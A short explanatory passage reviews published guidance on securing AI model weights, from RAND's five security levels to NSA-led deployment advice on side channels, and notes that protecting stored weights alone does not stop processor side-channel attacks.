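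Guidance on securing model weights is mainly about data centres. RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Its advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using confidential computing. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, does mention physical side channels, advising organisations to protect the hardware that stores their weights against emanations and side-channel techniques where feasible. But the attacks on weights measure the processor during a calculation, so protecting the storage alone would not stop them.
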